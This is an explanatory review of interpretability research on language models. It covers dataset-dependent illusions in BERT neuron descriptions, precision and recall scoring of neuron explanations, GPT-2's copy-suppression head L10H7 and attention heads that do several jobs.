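| Cluster of sentences | Dataset | Position | Score along (0.8, 0.6) | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
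| Questions about songs | Quora | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Questions about maths | Quora | (0, 3) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Dated events | Wikipedia | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Census figures | Wikipedia | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the top Quora sentences are all about songs and the top Wikipedia sentences all describe dated events. Along (0.6, 0.8), the Quora label changes from songs to maths. Each label describes whichever cluster in the dataset lies furthest along the direction, so both directions look meaningful on both datasets even though neither represents songs, maths or history.

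To test this explanation, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern, with an average score of 0.026 against 0.010 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The difference was statistically significant overall, but in only two of the four datasets individually. The researchers concluded that the patterns come mainly from local clusters. This is plausible, but the scores are low for such a strong conclusion, especially as at most 11 of the 58 top-activating sets had no pattern that both annotators saw.

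A few unusual sentences also ranked near the top for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the most atypical 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed these unusual sentences.

The last suggested cause is the annotators. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another found 23 in 40 sets. People are good at finding something that ten sentences have in common, but this can't explain the whole effect, because the annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences.

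### Meanings that hold in only one dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A *global* concept becomes more common along some direction from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept becomes more common along a direction only within the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction.

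Dataset-level concepts are a particular problem when studying a narrow distribution. A researcher can check the whole dataset, including weak activations, and find that the concept becomes more common as the activation rises. The description is correct for that dataset but still fails on the next one.

To look for such cases, the researchers took 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every dataset. For each neuron, they sorted each dataset's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a token became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. If the groups were in random order, a token would pass this test 1.7% of the time.

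| Where the token's frequency changed steadily | Share of neuron–token pairs |
|---|---|
| In a given dataset | 23–30% |
| In both of two given datasets | 7–11% |
| In all of three given datasets | 3–4% |
| In all four datasets | 1.9% |

So the great majority of relationships that hold in one dataset fail in at least one of the other three. For example, only about 7% of the pairs that pass on novels pass on all four datasets.

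Some directions do have a consistent meaning across all four datasets. If passing in one dataset had no bearing on passing in another, the rates for the four datasets would multiply to about 0.5%, and the actual figure of 1.9% is almost four times as high. The 1.7% is the chance of passing in one dataset, so it is not the baseline for passing in all four. Most of the tokens with the most consistent relationships are very general, including quotation marks, "can", "is" and "was", and none resembles a song title.

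The test probably undercounts the consistent relationships. A token that appears 100 times is spread over five groups of about 20, and random variation of about four per group can easily disrupt a weak trend. This noise partly explains the steep fall from one dataset to four.

### Neuron 221 is not a typical neuron

Neuron 221 is one entry in a vector and, unlike an ordinary neuron, has no nonlinear function of its own. Elhage and colleagues argue that in a space such as a word embedding, one could scramble the entries and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow without changing how the model behaves. They therefore see no reason to expect individual entries to be meaningful, and usually reserve the word "neuron" for directions that the architecture singles out. Barez and colleagues likewise note that the nonlinear functions inside a neuron layer single out individual entries, but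 nothing does so in the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

Random directions did as well as "neurons" in BERT's final vectors, which is unsurprising on this view. The result might not hold for ordinary neurons.

Studies of image networks disagree about whether single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that the images that most strongly activated a random combination had as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit, including in AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion about a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. Randomly rotating the space of 256 units in one layer, which mixes the units together but preserves all the information, reduced the number of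 distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%.

Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the top-activating images looked related. Bau and colleagues used a stricter test. They compared each unit with more than a thousand labelled concepts across a broad set of images, and a unit scored lower if it responded where a concept was absent or failed to respond where it was present. Individual units did stand out on this test. It is quite possible that real neurons are special and that reading top-activating examples is too lenient a test to show it.

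The findings may also not generalise far, because BERT dates from 2018 and the study covers only a few dozen directions in one of its layers. The researchers looked informally at two earlier layers and thought the illusion occurred there too. They did not test for superposition, which could produce similar results, so neuron 221 might respond to three real features or to none.

### Precision and recall

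Reading top-activating examples answers only one of two questions about a description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that the choice of dataset matters, but think that this was another reason for the BERT illusion. They treat a description as a prediction of when a neuron will be active, which gives two measures:

recall = the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the description

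precision = the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron

(Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept.)

Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and the dataset has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has 100% recall, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is only 50%. "Dog" has 100% precision and 67% recall. Only "pet" scores 100% on both. Someone who looks only at the pictures that activate the neuron can't tell that "animal" is too broad.

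*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a precision failure in a sparse autoencoder feature whose public label was about instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature. Texts written to fit a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured precision and recall for descriptions of ordinary neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of about 300,000 neurons. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions from those that scored at least 0.8, which were roughly the top 0.6%. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

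The original scores missed this because the researchers had used five top-activating examples and five random ones as test inputs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Its top examples all contain "2000", and five random texts are very unlikely to contain "2001", so the wrong label will usually get a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues used two checks based on this kind of failure to test 18 measures for scoring descriptions. In the first, they randomly removed half of the correct labels for a concept, as if the description were too narrow. In the second, they doubled the number of labelled inputs by adding random ones, as if the description were too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. In a separate test, they used neurons whose function they already knew and checked how reliably each measure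 ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result.

| Measure | Score fell when labels were removed | Score fell when labels were added | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| F1, which combines the two | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

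The two middle columns give the share of neurons for which the score fell, averaged over eight experimental settings. Five of the 18 measures passed both checks, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Most of the others failed because neurons usually activate on few inputs and concepts usually appear in few. If a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labeled with it changes only about 0.1% of all the labels, which hardly affects a measure such as overall accuracy.

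Researchers have relied on recall partly because it is cheaper to measure, since people only have to label the inputs that activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that labelling a whole image dataset for one neuron and one description would cost about $600.

### Whether a better score would have exposed the illusion

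Measuring the correlation between a question's topic and the neuron's activation could have raised doubts about neuron 221 using the Quora dataset alone. Suppose 100 of the 164,246 questions are about the meaning of songs, and their average activation is 5 standard deviations above the dataset mean. These questions could easily fill the top ten. But the correlation between being a song question and activation would be only about 0.12, because nearly all the variation in activation comes from the other questions. A researcher who saw this correlation would not have concluded that the neuron simply represents songs.

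Oikarinen and colleagues are right that looking only at strong activations can create an illusion of meaning, but no measure can make up for missing inputs. Suppose a neuron responds equally to song questions and to dated events, and to nothing else. If a Quora sample contains no dated events, the description "song questions" has perfect precision, perfect recall and a correlation of 1. If Wikipedia text is then added, so that the data contain 100 song questions and 300 dated events, precision is still perfect but recall falls to 25%. Recall reveals the mistake in this example, but only once the dataset includes the inputs that the description leaves out.

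The same limit applies to statistical guarantees. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives formulas for how far a description's score on a sample can be from its true value. With 164,246 inputs, the measured accuracy of a single description will be within about 0.34 percentage points of the true figure, with 95% confidence. But the guarantee assumes a random sample from the distribution of interest, so a precise result from Quora questions does not extend to Wikipedia. The paper's stability test draws 100 new samples from the same dataset, so it would not detect a change of meaning between datasets either.

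All these measures also apply only to components whose activity on an input is a single number, so Oikarinen and colleagues leave out attention heads.

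## A GPT-2 attention head described first from one task and then from its training data

An attention head has no single activation, so researchers have to test descriptions of it in other ways. One of the most thorough attempts to describe what a head does on ordinary text was for L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. This OpenAI language model has 12 layers of 12 heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero. Researchers had first described L10H7 from a single task and gave it a name that proved much too narrow.

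### A head that lowers the right answer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", not "John". The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

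To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names. For a few heads, this made the gap between the two names' logits much smaller. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so the researchers called them name mover heads. For L10H7 and L11H10, the swap made the gap larger. These two also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit, so the researchers called them negative name mover heads.

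To check the label against the weights, the researchers passed the vectors for names through each head's OV circuit with the sign reversed and looked for the same name among the top five output tokens. It appeared 98% of the time for the negative name movers, against 12% for an average head. But they tried only names, so they couldn't tell from this check whether the heads suppress names specifically or any token they attend to.

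It was unclear why a model would learn to work against its correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge", since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. They also mentioned early signs of heads that work against the right answer in other tasks.

Meanwhile, researchers at Anthropic had used repeated sequences of random tokens to find similar heads in other models. In a post about their later work on L10H7, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing illustrate the behaviour with a text that contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack". At the second "Barack", these heads attend to "Obama" and make it less likely, where an induction head would make it more likely, so they came to be known as anti-induction heads.

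### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue that both labels describe the same general behaviour, which has three steps. For example, the text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war".

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", simply because it has already appeared.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
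3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

With the head ablated, the model predicts "love and love". In another example, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" should continue with "passwords", but the earlier layers favour "Adobe", which L10H7 suppresses.

The same steps explain the behaviour on the original task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so L10H7 attends to it and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Here the copied token happens to be correct. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 suppresses the tokens that induction heads copy.

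McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks to test whether the two behaviours go together. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 was near the extreme. This restriction favours their argument because it excludes heads that show only one of the behaviours. They found some such heads when they measured copy suppression on ordinary text instead. Evidence for a single mechanism in L10H7 therefore has to come from studying L10H7 itself.

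### Four tests of the description

The researchers began with OpenWebText, a public replica of the data that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They replaced L10H7's output with its average and looked for the places where this most increased the loss, the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. The top 5% of places accounted for half of the head's total benefit. From these they took a sample, and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

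- one of the model's ten leading predictions just before L10H7 was a token that had already appeared in the text;
- that token was among the two that L10H7 attended to most;
- it was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three. This is a strict standard, but the sample has the same weakness as top-activating examples. It contains only places where the head was especially useful, so it provides little evidence about the other 95%.

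The next two tests needed no text at all, because the researchers calculated what the head's weights would do with each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For the OV circuit, they computed

change in logits = W_U W_OV e(t)

where e(t) is the vector for token t after the model's first layer of neurons, and W_U is the matrix that converts vectors into logits. The result shows how every logit would change if the head attended only to t. For 84.70% of tokens, the logit of t itself was among the ten that fell most. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of", "the", "their" and "this". A test on names would have missed both the breadth of the behaviour and these exceptions.

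For the QK circuit, they imagined that the model was predicting some token p and calculated how strongly the head would attend to each token t:

score = u(p)ᵀ W_QK e(t)

Here u(p) is the output direction for p, the direction a vector has to move in to raise p's logit. For 95.72% of tokens, p itself had the highest score in the vocabulary.

The head seems to attend to tokens the model is about to predict, rather than to repeats of the current token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so the head might only have been matching similar vectors and so attending to repeats. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation with e(p) in place of u(p), treating p as the current token instead of the predicted one. The match became much worse, with the typical token ranking around 70th instead of first.

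The last test used OpenWebText again and included every pair of tokens where L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention from one to the other. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Pairs were included whether or not the head improved the prediction, so this result partly makes up for the selective sample in the first test.

In 42% of pairs in the fourth test, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it. When the head attended to "prisons", for example, it suppressed "prison" most. McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that "semantic copy suppression" might be a better description.

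### Measuring how much of the head's effect the description explains

A head could pass all four tests and still do many other things. To estimate how much else L10H7 does, the researchers removed everything from it except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

The ablation applies two filters at each position in the text. The attention filter keeps what the head reads from an earlier token only if that token is in the top 5% of those the model is currently predicting, and replaces the rest with an average. The output filter then limits what the head writes. After the head reads "love", for example, the filter keeps only the part of the output that lies along the output direction for "love", and only if that part lowers its logit.

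The researchers measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token i the probability πᵢ and the altered model gives it πᵢ′, then

KL divergence = the sum over i of πᵢ log(πᵢ / πᵢ′)

This is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText for two alterations. D_MA is the average divergence after replacing the head's entire direct contribution to the output with its mean. D_CSPA is the average after applying the two filters, which the researchers call copy suppression-preserving ablation. The share of the effect explained is

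1 − (D_CSPA / D_MA)

Suppose that only "love" and "war" are possible, and that the three versions of the model give these probabilities:

| Version of the model | "love" | "war" | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Head replaced by its mean | 50% | 50% | 0.193 |
| Only copy suppression kept | 30% | 70% | 0.026 |

The share explained is 1 − (0.026 / 0.193), or about 87%.

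The figure for L10H7 was 76.9%. The attention filter alone preserved 95.2% of the effect and the output filter alone 81.1%, so most of the loss came from discarding parts of the head's output. The discarded parts probably include the suppression of related words such as "prison".

McDougall and colleagues also divided the positions in OpenWebText into 100 equal groups by how much the predictions changed when they replaced the head's output with its mean. In the group with the largest change, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

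### What 76.9% does and does not cover

The 76.9% score measures how well copy suppression alone reproduces the head's effect on the model's predictions, not how often the head performs it. The score can be high even when much of that effect is missing. In the example, keeping only copy suppression moves the probability of "love" two-thirds of the way back from 50% to 20%, yet the score is 87%. This is because small changes in the predictions affect the KL divergence roughly in proportion to their square. If the filters removed the same fraction of the head's effect everywhere, a score of 76.9% would mean that nearly half of it was missing, because 0.48² is about 0.23.

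When the researchers applied the same ablations to other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50%, although none matched L10H7. A high score therefore results partly from the method, so zero is not the natural baseline.

The result also changes with what one measures and what one keeps:

| What the researchers kept | What they measured | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression, as defined by the two filters | KL divergence | 76.9% |
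| The same | Average change in loss | 82% |
| The same | Average size of the change in loss, whether up or down | 45% |
| Attention based only on the output direction of each predicted token | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

The 45% is low partly because L10H7 makes the model's predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. These changes cancel in the average change in loss but not in the average size of the change. KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens that the model considers unlikely. If the head lowers the probability of the correct next token from one in a million to one in two million, the loss changes noticeably but the KL divergence barely changes. McDougall and colleagues had used KL divergence for many of their measurements without realising this, so they later listed it among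 the lessons of the project.

The last two rows of the table concern a more basic gap. The researchers acknowledge that they did not show what determines when L10H7 acts or how strongly. In the main ablation, they chose which tokens the head could read from but took the strength of its attention from the real model. This showed that the head mostly acts on tokens the model is predicting. When they tried to recompute the attention from the predicted tokens' output directions alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect.

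This is far from the 95.72% in the QK test, which used an idealised input containing only one predicted token. Real vectors contain much more, and some of it clearly matters to the head. The researchers had long been convinced that the output direction was the main input, because every experiment they had run supported this. They found out otherwise only when they intervened on real vectors. A test can cover the entire vocabulary and still use inputs unlike anything the head normally receives.

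The percentage covers only the head's direct contribution to the output, not its effects through later layers. That omission seems minor here, because removing the direct contribution raised the average loss by about 0.010, while removing the indirect effects raised it by 0.0016. Up to half of the indirect effect on loss passes through L11H10, which also does copy suppression and partly makes up for L10H7 when the researchers remove it.

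An average over OpenWebText could also hide a second, rare function. Copy suppression leaves 11.9% of the head's effect unexplained at the 1% of positions where the head matters most. If we assume for simplicity that the head matters equally at all of these positions, an unrelated function could account for the entire unexplained part by occupying 11.9% of them, or about one token in 840 of ordinary text. That function could be the most important thing the head does in some uncommon kind of document.

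The researchers looked for signs of this. With the adjusted version of the attention test, the predictions still changed substantially in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of the 57, the head had attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than expected by chance. They concluded that their approximation was probably missing copy suppression of proper nouns, rather than that the head was doing something else. That is reasonable evidence against a common second job, but a sample of 6,000 is too small to rule out one that occurs once in 100,000 tokens.

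In the preprint of the paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced L10H7 as a head with "one main role across the entire training distribution". The evidence supports calling this role the main one well, but doesn't show that it is the only one. The evidence is also an average over the training distribution, so the description may not hold for every kind of text in it.

### A real behaviour with too narrow a name

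Wang and colleagues' original label is still misleading, because it makes a feature of their prompts sound like part of the head's function. They correctly measured that L10H7 lowers the logits of names on the indirect-object task. But only names were available to copy, so a head that suppresses copied tokens in general could only suppress names. "Anti-induction" has the same problem, because in repeated random text the induction heads do the copying. McDougall and colleagues warn that anyone who studied just one of these datasets might wrongly conclude that the head was using details of the task.

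This is the milder kind of error, in which the head does one general job and the label describes only part of it. The label would still have misled someone who removed L10H7 to make the model more confident about names, because removing it would also have made the model more likely to write "love and love".

The broader description also helps explain why the gap between the two names shrank by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. They found that other heads took over some of the copying. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 also have much less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", which accounts for 39% of the compensation. The label "negative name mover" gave no reason to expect this, because it left out the head's response to the model's own predictions.

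The weight test that gave 98% for names was similar to the one that later gave 84.70% for the vocabulary. Running the first test on some ordinary nouns would have been enough to suggest the problem earlier.

### A third task, where the head seems to favour the truth

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts that contradict what it has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of 10,000 prompts, the model ranked the false answer above the true one. Two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of all the heads' support for the true answer. Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false answer by five made the true answer rank higher in about half of cases, up from 4%.

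On this task, the head appears to help the model give the correct answer, although it had earlier seemed to work against it. Ortu and colleagues noticed that it does so by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple", and they related this to copy suppression. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), found the same. But these prompts always contain a falsehood, so they can't show whether the heads suppress false statements in particular or anything the model is about to copy.

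Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, distinguished the two explanations by putting the true answer in the prompt. If the heads selectively suppressed falsehoods, strengthening the heads should have done little harm. Instead, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The heads suppressed the copied answer even when it was right, as the copy suppression account predicts.

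They also found that in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as when a product's name includes its maker's. With the attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent improvement in factual recall probably came from copying from a different part of the prompt.

The intervention is rather artificial. Multiplying an attention weight of 0.3 by ten gives 3, which the head could never produce. The researchers also strengthened L10H7 and L11H10 together, so the result doesn't show the effect of either head alone. The experiment still tested the description on a prediction that hadn't been used to develop it, and the prediction held.

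Both heads opposed the copied answer in every category, such as languages or locations, but their strength varied between categories. Other heads were less consistent. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, one head favoured the false answer when it was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over the dataset was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A researcher who looked only at the average would have dismissed the head, even though all the prompts came from one task.

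### Why a model would learn such a head

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why these heads form. The heads might reduce overconfidence, much as Wang and colleagues guessed. As evidence, removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident overall. The heads might instead correct a crude tendency to repeat earlier words, which other heads learn first. Or they might counteract a model's tendency to predict the current token again, a side effect of using the same matrix for inputs and outputs. This last reason can't be the full explanation, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which use two separate matrices.

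One test they proposed was to check saved copies of a model from different points in training to see when the suppressing heads appear. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since done something similar with Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Early in training, the models temporarily give the wrong name, the one that appears twice, a higher probability than the right one. In the 160-million-parameter model, the right name was ahead in only 32% of prompts at the lowest point. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, while the head that would later suppress it gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early model recovered between 35% and 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on the model's size.

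This order of events fits the idea that suppression develops to correct earlier copying, but it isn't direct evidence about L10H7, which belongs to a different model and mainly suppresses the name that appears once. Dahiya and Blondin also picked their suppressing head for its effect on repeated names in this one task. That head may well be a general copy suppressor, but results from this task can't show that, just as they couldn't for L10H7.

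Larger models may not have such a clear example. In the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying on ordinary text, but their effects were much weaker. On the indirect-object task, they found no division into heads that support the right name and heads that oppose it. Someone who studied Llama-2 using only that task could easily have concluded that the models had no copy suppression.

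## Attention heads that do several unrelated jobs

The first name for L10H7 was too narrow, but a broader one covers most of what the head does. Some heads may have no such name. The clearest early example is head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4, counting from zero) in a small language model trained on ordinary text and Python code. The model has four layers of attention heads and no neurons.

### One head in two places

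In 2023, researchers studied how this model completes docstrings, the notes in which Python programmers describe a function. In one common style, the docstring for a function with the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last" has a line for each argument, in order, each starting with ":param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the model should follow the next ":param" with "files". It chose the right argument about 75% of the time.

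A model could solve this by counting lines, or by choosing an argument that the docstring hasn't used yet. The researchers added extra arguments to the definition so that neither method would work, and the model still chose the right name in 56% of prompts, where guessing would give 17%. They then swapped activations between prompts with different argument names to find the heads that carried the information. Head 1.4 mattered in two places:

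- At the comma after "size" in the definition, it attends to "size" and copies information about it to the comma. A head in the next layer passes this on to "files".
- At the third "param", it attends to the word that followed the second "param", which is again "size", and copies information about that.

Heads in the last layer can then match the two pieces of information and output "files".

Head 1.4 acts as both a previous-token head and an induction head. The researchers called it a "fuzzy" previous-token head because it spreads its attention over the last few tokens. To separate the two behaviours, they wrote short prompts made of a special token, three random words A, B and C, and the same special token again. At the end of such a prompt, an induction head should attend to A and a previous-token head to C.

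| Special token | Where head 1.4 attends from its second occurrence |
|---|---|
| "param", or a new line with six spaces | Mainly A, like an induction head |
| Comma | Itself and the last few tokens |
| Equals sign | Much the same, but less to itself |
| Most other words, such as "lemon" | The marker at the start of the text |

The researchers took the last pattern to mean that the head is inactive, because a head has to attend to some token even when it has nothing useful to copy.

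However, the current token doesn't fully explain the head's behavior. When the researchers replaced C with an equals sign, the head seemed to switch to induction at the second comma. They thought this might help with default values such as "size=None,", where the token just before the comma is "None" and the argument's name is further back.

### The same head on training data

A follow-up study sampled 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data and collected about 5 million rows of head 1.4's attention pattern, each showing how the head divides its attention at one token. The researchers defined a few simple behaviours and assigned a row to one of them, or to a mix of previous-token and induction behaviour, if that behaviour or mix accounted for at least 95% of the row's pattern.

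Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour overall, followed by inactivity and then by rows that fitted no category. The unclassified share was much larger for some tokens. For new lines followed by three or seven spaces, it was about 87%.

An unclassified row isn't necessarily evidence of another job. A row with 90% of its attention on the last few tokens would fail the 95% rule, although most people would call it previous-token behaviour. But in many of the indentation rows, the researchers consistently saw the head attend from one indented line to an earlier line with more indentation. They believed this pattern accounted for most of the unclassified rows at those two tokens, but didn't count them.

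To find out whether the model uses these behaviours, they chose three and wrote a prompt template for each, based on code from the training data. At the one position in each prompt where the behaviour occurred, they forced the head to attend only to the start marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
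| Attending to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The head clearly matters for all three behaviours. In the last one, the right token's average probability fell by 47 percentage points, the largest drop of the three. The token had started so far ahead that it usually stayed in first place, so this behaviour looks the least important if we count only how often the right token comes first.

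These numbers don't measure how often the head does each job, because the researchers built the templates to bring out these behaviours. The prompts within a template were also very similar. All 120 induction prompts used one of three token pairs as the pattern to copy, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

### Three templates, three names

A researcher who had only the induction template would see head 1.4 attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Disabling the head there would cut the model's success from 93% to 25%, while disabling it at any other position would lower the probability of the right answer by less than five percentage points. This is good evidence that the head performs induction on these prompts, so the researcher would naturally call it an induction head.

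A researcher who followed the same procedure with one of the other templates would call the head an "indentation head" or a "previous-token head". Each researcher's attention pattern and ablation would agree, and more prompts from the same template would only make them more confident.

The docstring researchers noticed two jobs because their prompts happened to require both. Those prompts gave them no reason to look for the indentation behaviour, which appeared only in the wider sample of code.

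Removing head 1.4 to stop the model repeating patterns would also damage its handling of indentation and class definitions. Kadem and Zheng cite this head as a reason to be careful with ablation, and add that each head performs more functions in larger models. Head 1.4 can't support the claim about larger models, because it comes from a very small model with no neurons that could perform some of these functions.

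### Whether the jobs share a rule

The follow-up researchers suggested that a model gains from using one head for many purposes because this saves parameters. That explanation assumes the purposes are separate. Luger and colleagues raise the possibility that a head's apparently different behaviours are all cases of one shared template.

There is some reason to suspect that head 1.4's first two jobs are the same job. In the docstring task, the head copies information about "size" in both cases, and each time "size" is the most recent argument name. At a comma in a plain list of arguments, that name is the previous token. After a default value, it is the word that followed the previous comma, and after ":param" it is the word that followed the previous ":param". The rule "find the latest argument name" would therefore cover the previous-token behaviour, the induction behaviour and the odd switch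 at the equals sign.

Neither study tested this idea. One could test it with a function whose first argument has the default value "None", in a file with no earlier comma. At the first comma, an induction head would have nothing to match, and a previous-token head would attend to "None". A head that detects argument names should still attend to the name.

Even if the idea passed, it would not obviously explain the attention to bigger indentations, or what the head does in web text without code. The correct description might be a shorter list rather than a single rule. Nobody can settle this from attention patterns alone, because one general rule can produce the same pattern as several special ones.

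### Successor heads

Researchers in 2023 also described successor heads, which attend to an item in an ordered series, such as a day or a number, and raise the probability of the next one. They found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The heads seemed to rely on shared features that track a number's remainder after division by 10, so 3, 13 and 23 have the same feature.

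This is a broad job. Someone who tested the head only on days of the week would call it a weekday head, which would be too narrow in the same way as "negative name mover". He and colleagues pointed out that such heads also handle acronyms and copying. Completing an acronym means finding the first letter of the next word in a name, which has little to do with counting.

In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Ameisen and Batson (2024) repeated part of the work in an 18-layer model. They passed each item in a set of numbers, letters, days and months through every head's OV circuit and checked which other item in the set the output promoted most. In the best head, this was the item's successor about 80% of the time. In the second best, the figure was about 60%, and the errors mostly promoted another item of a similar kind, such as the wrong number.

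The comparison included only items from those series, so a head that responded to "Monday" by raising "Tuesday" by 2 and "morning" by 5 would still count as correct. The test of L10H7's weights could have revealed a stronger response to something unexpected, which this comparison couldn't, because it ranked each token against the whole vocabulary.

Ameisen and Batson also ran the model on the series themselves, such as "1 2 3 4 5", and replaced each head's output with its average. The three heads that looked most like successor heads from their weights ranked first, third and fifth in how much this hurt the model's prediction of the next item. These heads therefore matter for continuing a series, but Ameisen and Batson left open whether the model also uses them to number lists, to move from one year to the next or to write sentences like "The next day, Tuesday".

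They also found some common structure among jobs that seem separate. The best head's response to "1" favoured not only "2" but also "two", "second" and "February", and it lowered earlier items in the same series. They described each head as a weighted sum of simpler patterns, using independent component analysis, a method for splitting mixed signals into their sources. One pattern moved an item to its successor, another copied the item, and others raised or lowered a whole category, such as all Roman numerals.

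Copying and counting could therefore share some machinery, since both need to produce something from the right series, though counting also moves one step along it. That would make them more closely related than they first appear, but it wouldn't explain acronyms. The analysis covered only how heads map these items to one another, so it could not have found a pattern for acronyms or anything else outside the series.

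### How one set of weights can hold several jobs

The follow-up researchers tried to work out how head 1.4 combines its jobs and reported no meaningful progress. The general mathematics is easier. Any QK circuit can be written as a sum of simple terms:

xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ = the sum over k of sₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each uₖ is a direction in the vector of the current token, each vₖ is a direction in the vector of a token it might attend to, and sₖ is the strength of the pair. A term contributes to the score only if the current token's vector has a nonzero component along uₖ and the other token's vector has one along vₖ. This way of splitting a matrix, called singular value decomposition, always makes the uₖ perpendicular to one another and the vₖ perpendicular to one another.

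In an invented example, a head has two such terms. The first adds 10 to the score when the current token is "param" and the other token followed an earlier "param". The second adds 10 when the current token is a new line with three spaces and the other is a new line with seven. The start marker always scores 5, and the text contains one suitable target for each term.

| Current token | Attention to the word after "param" | Attention to the line with seven spaces | Attention to the start marker |
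|---|---|---|---|
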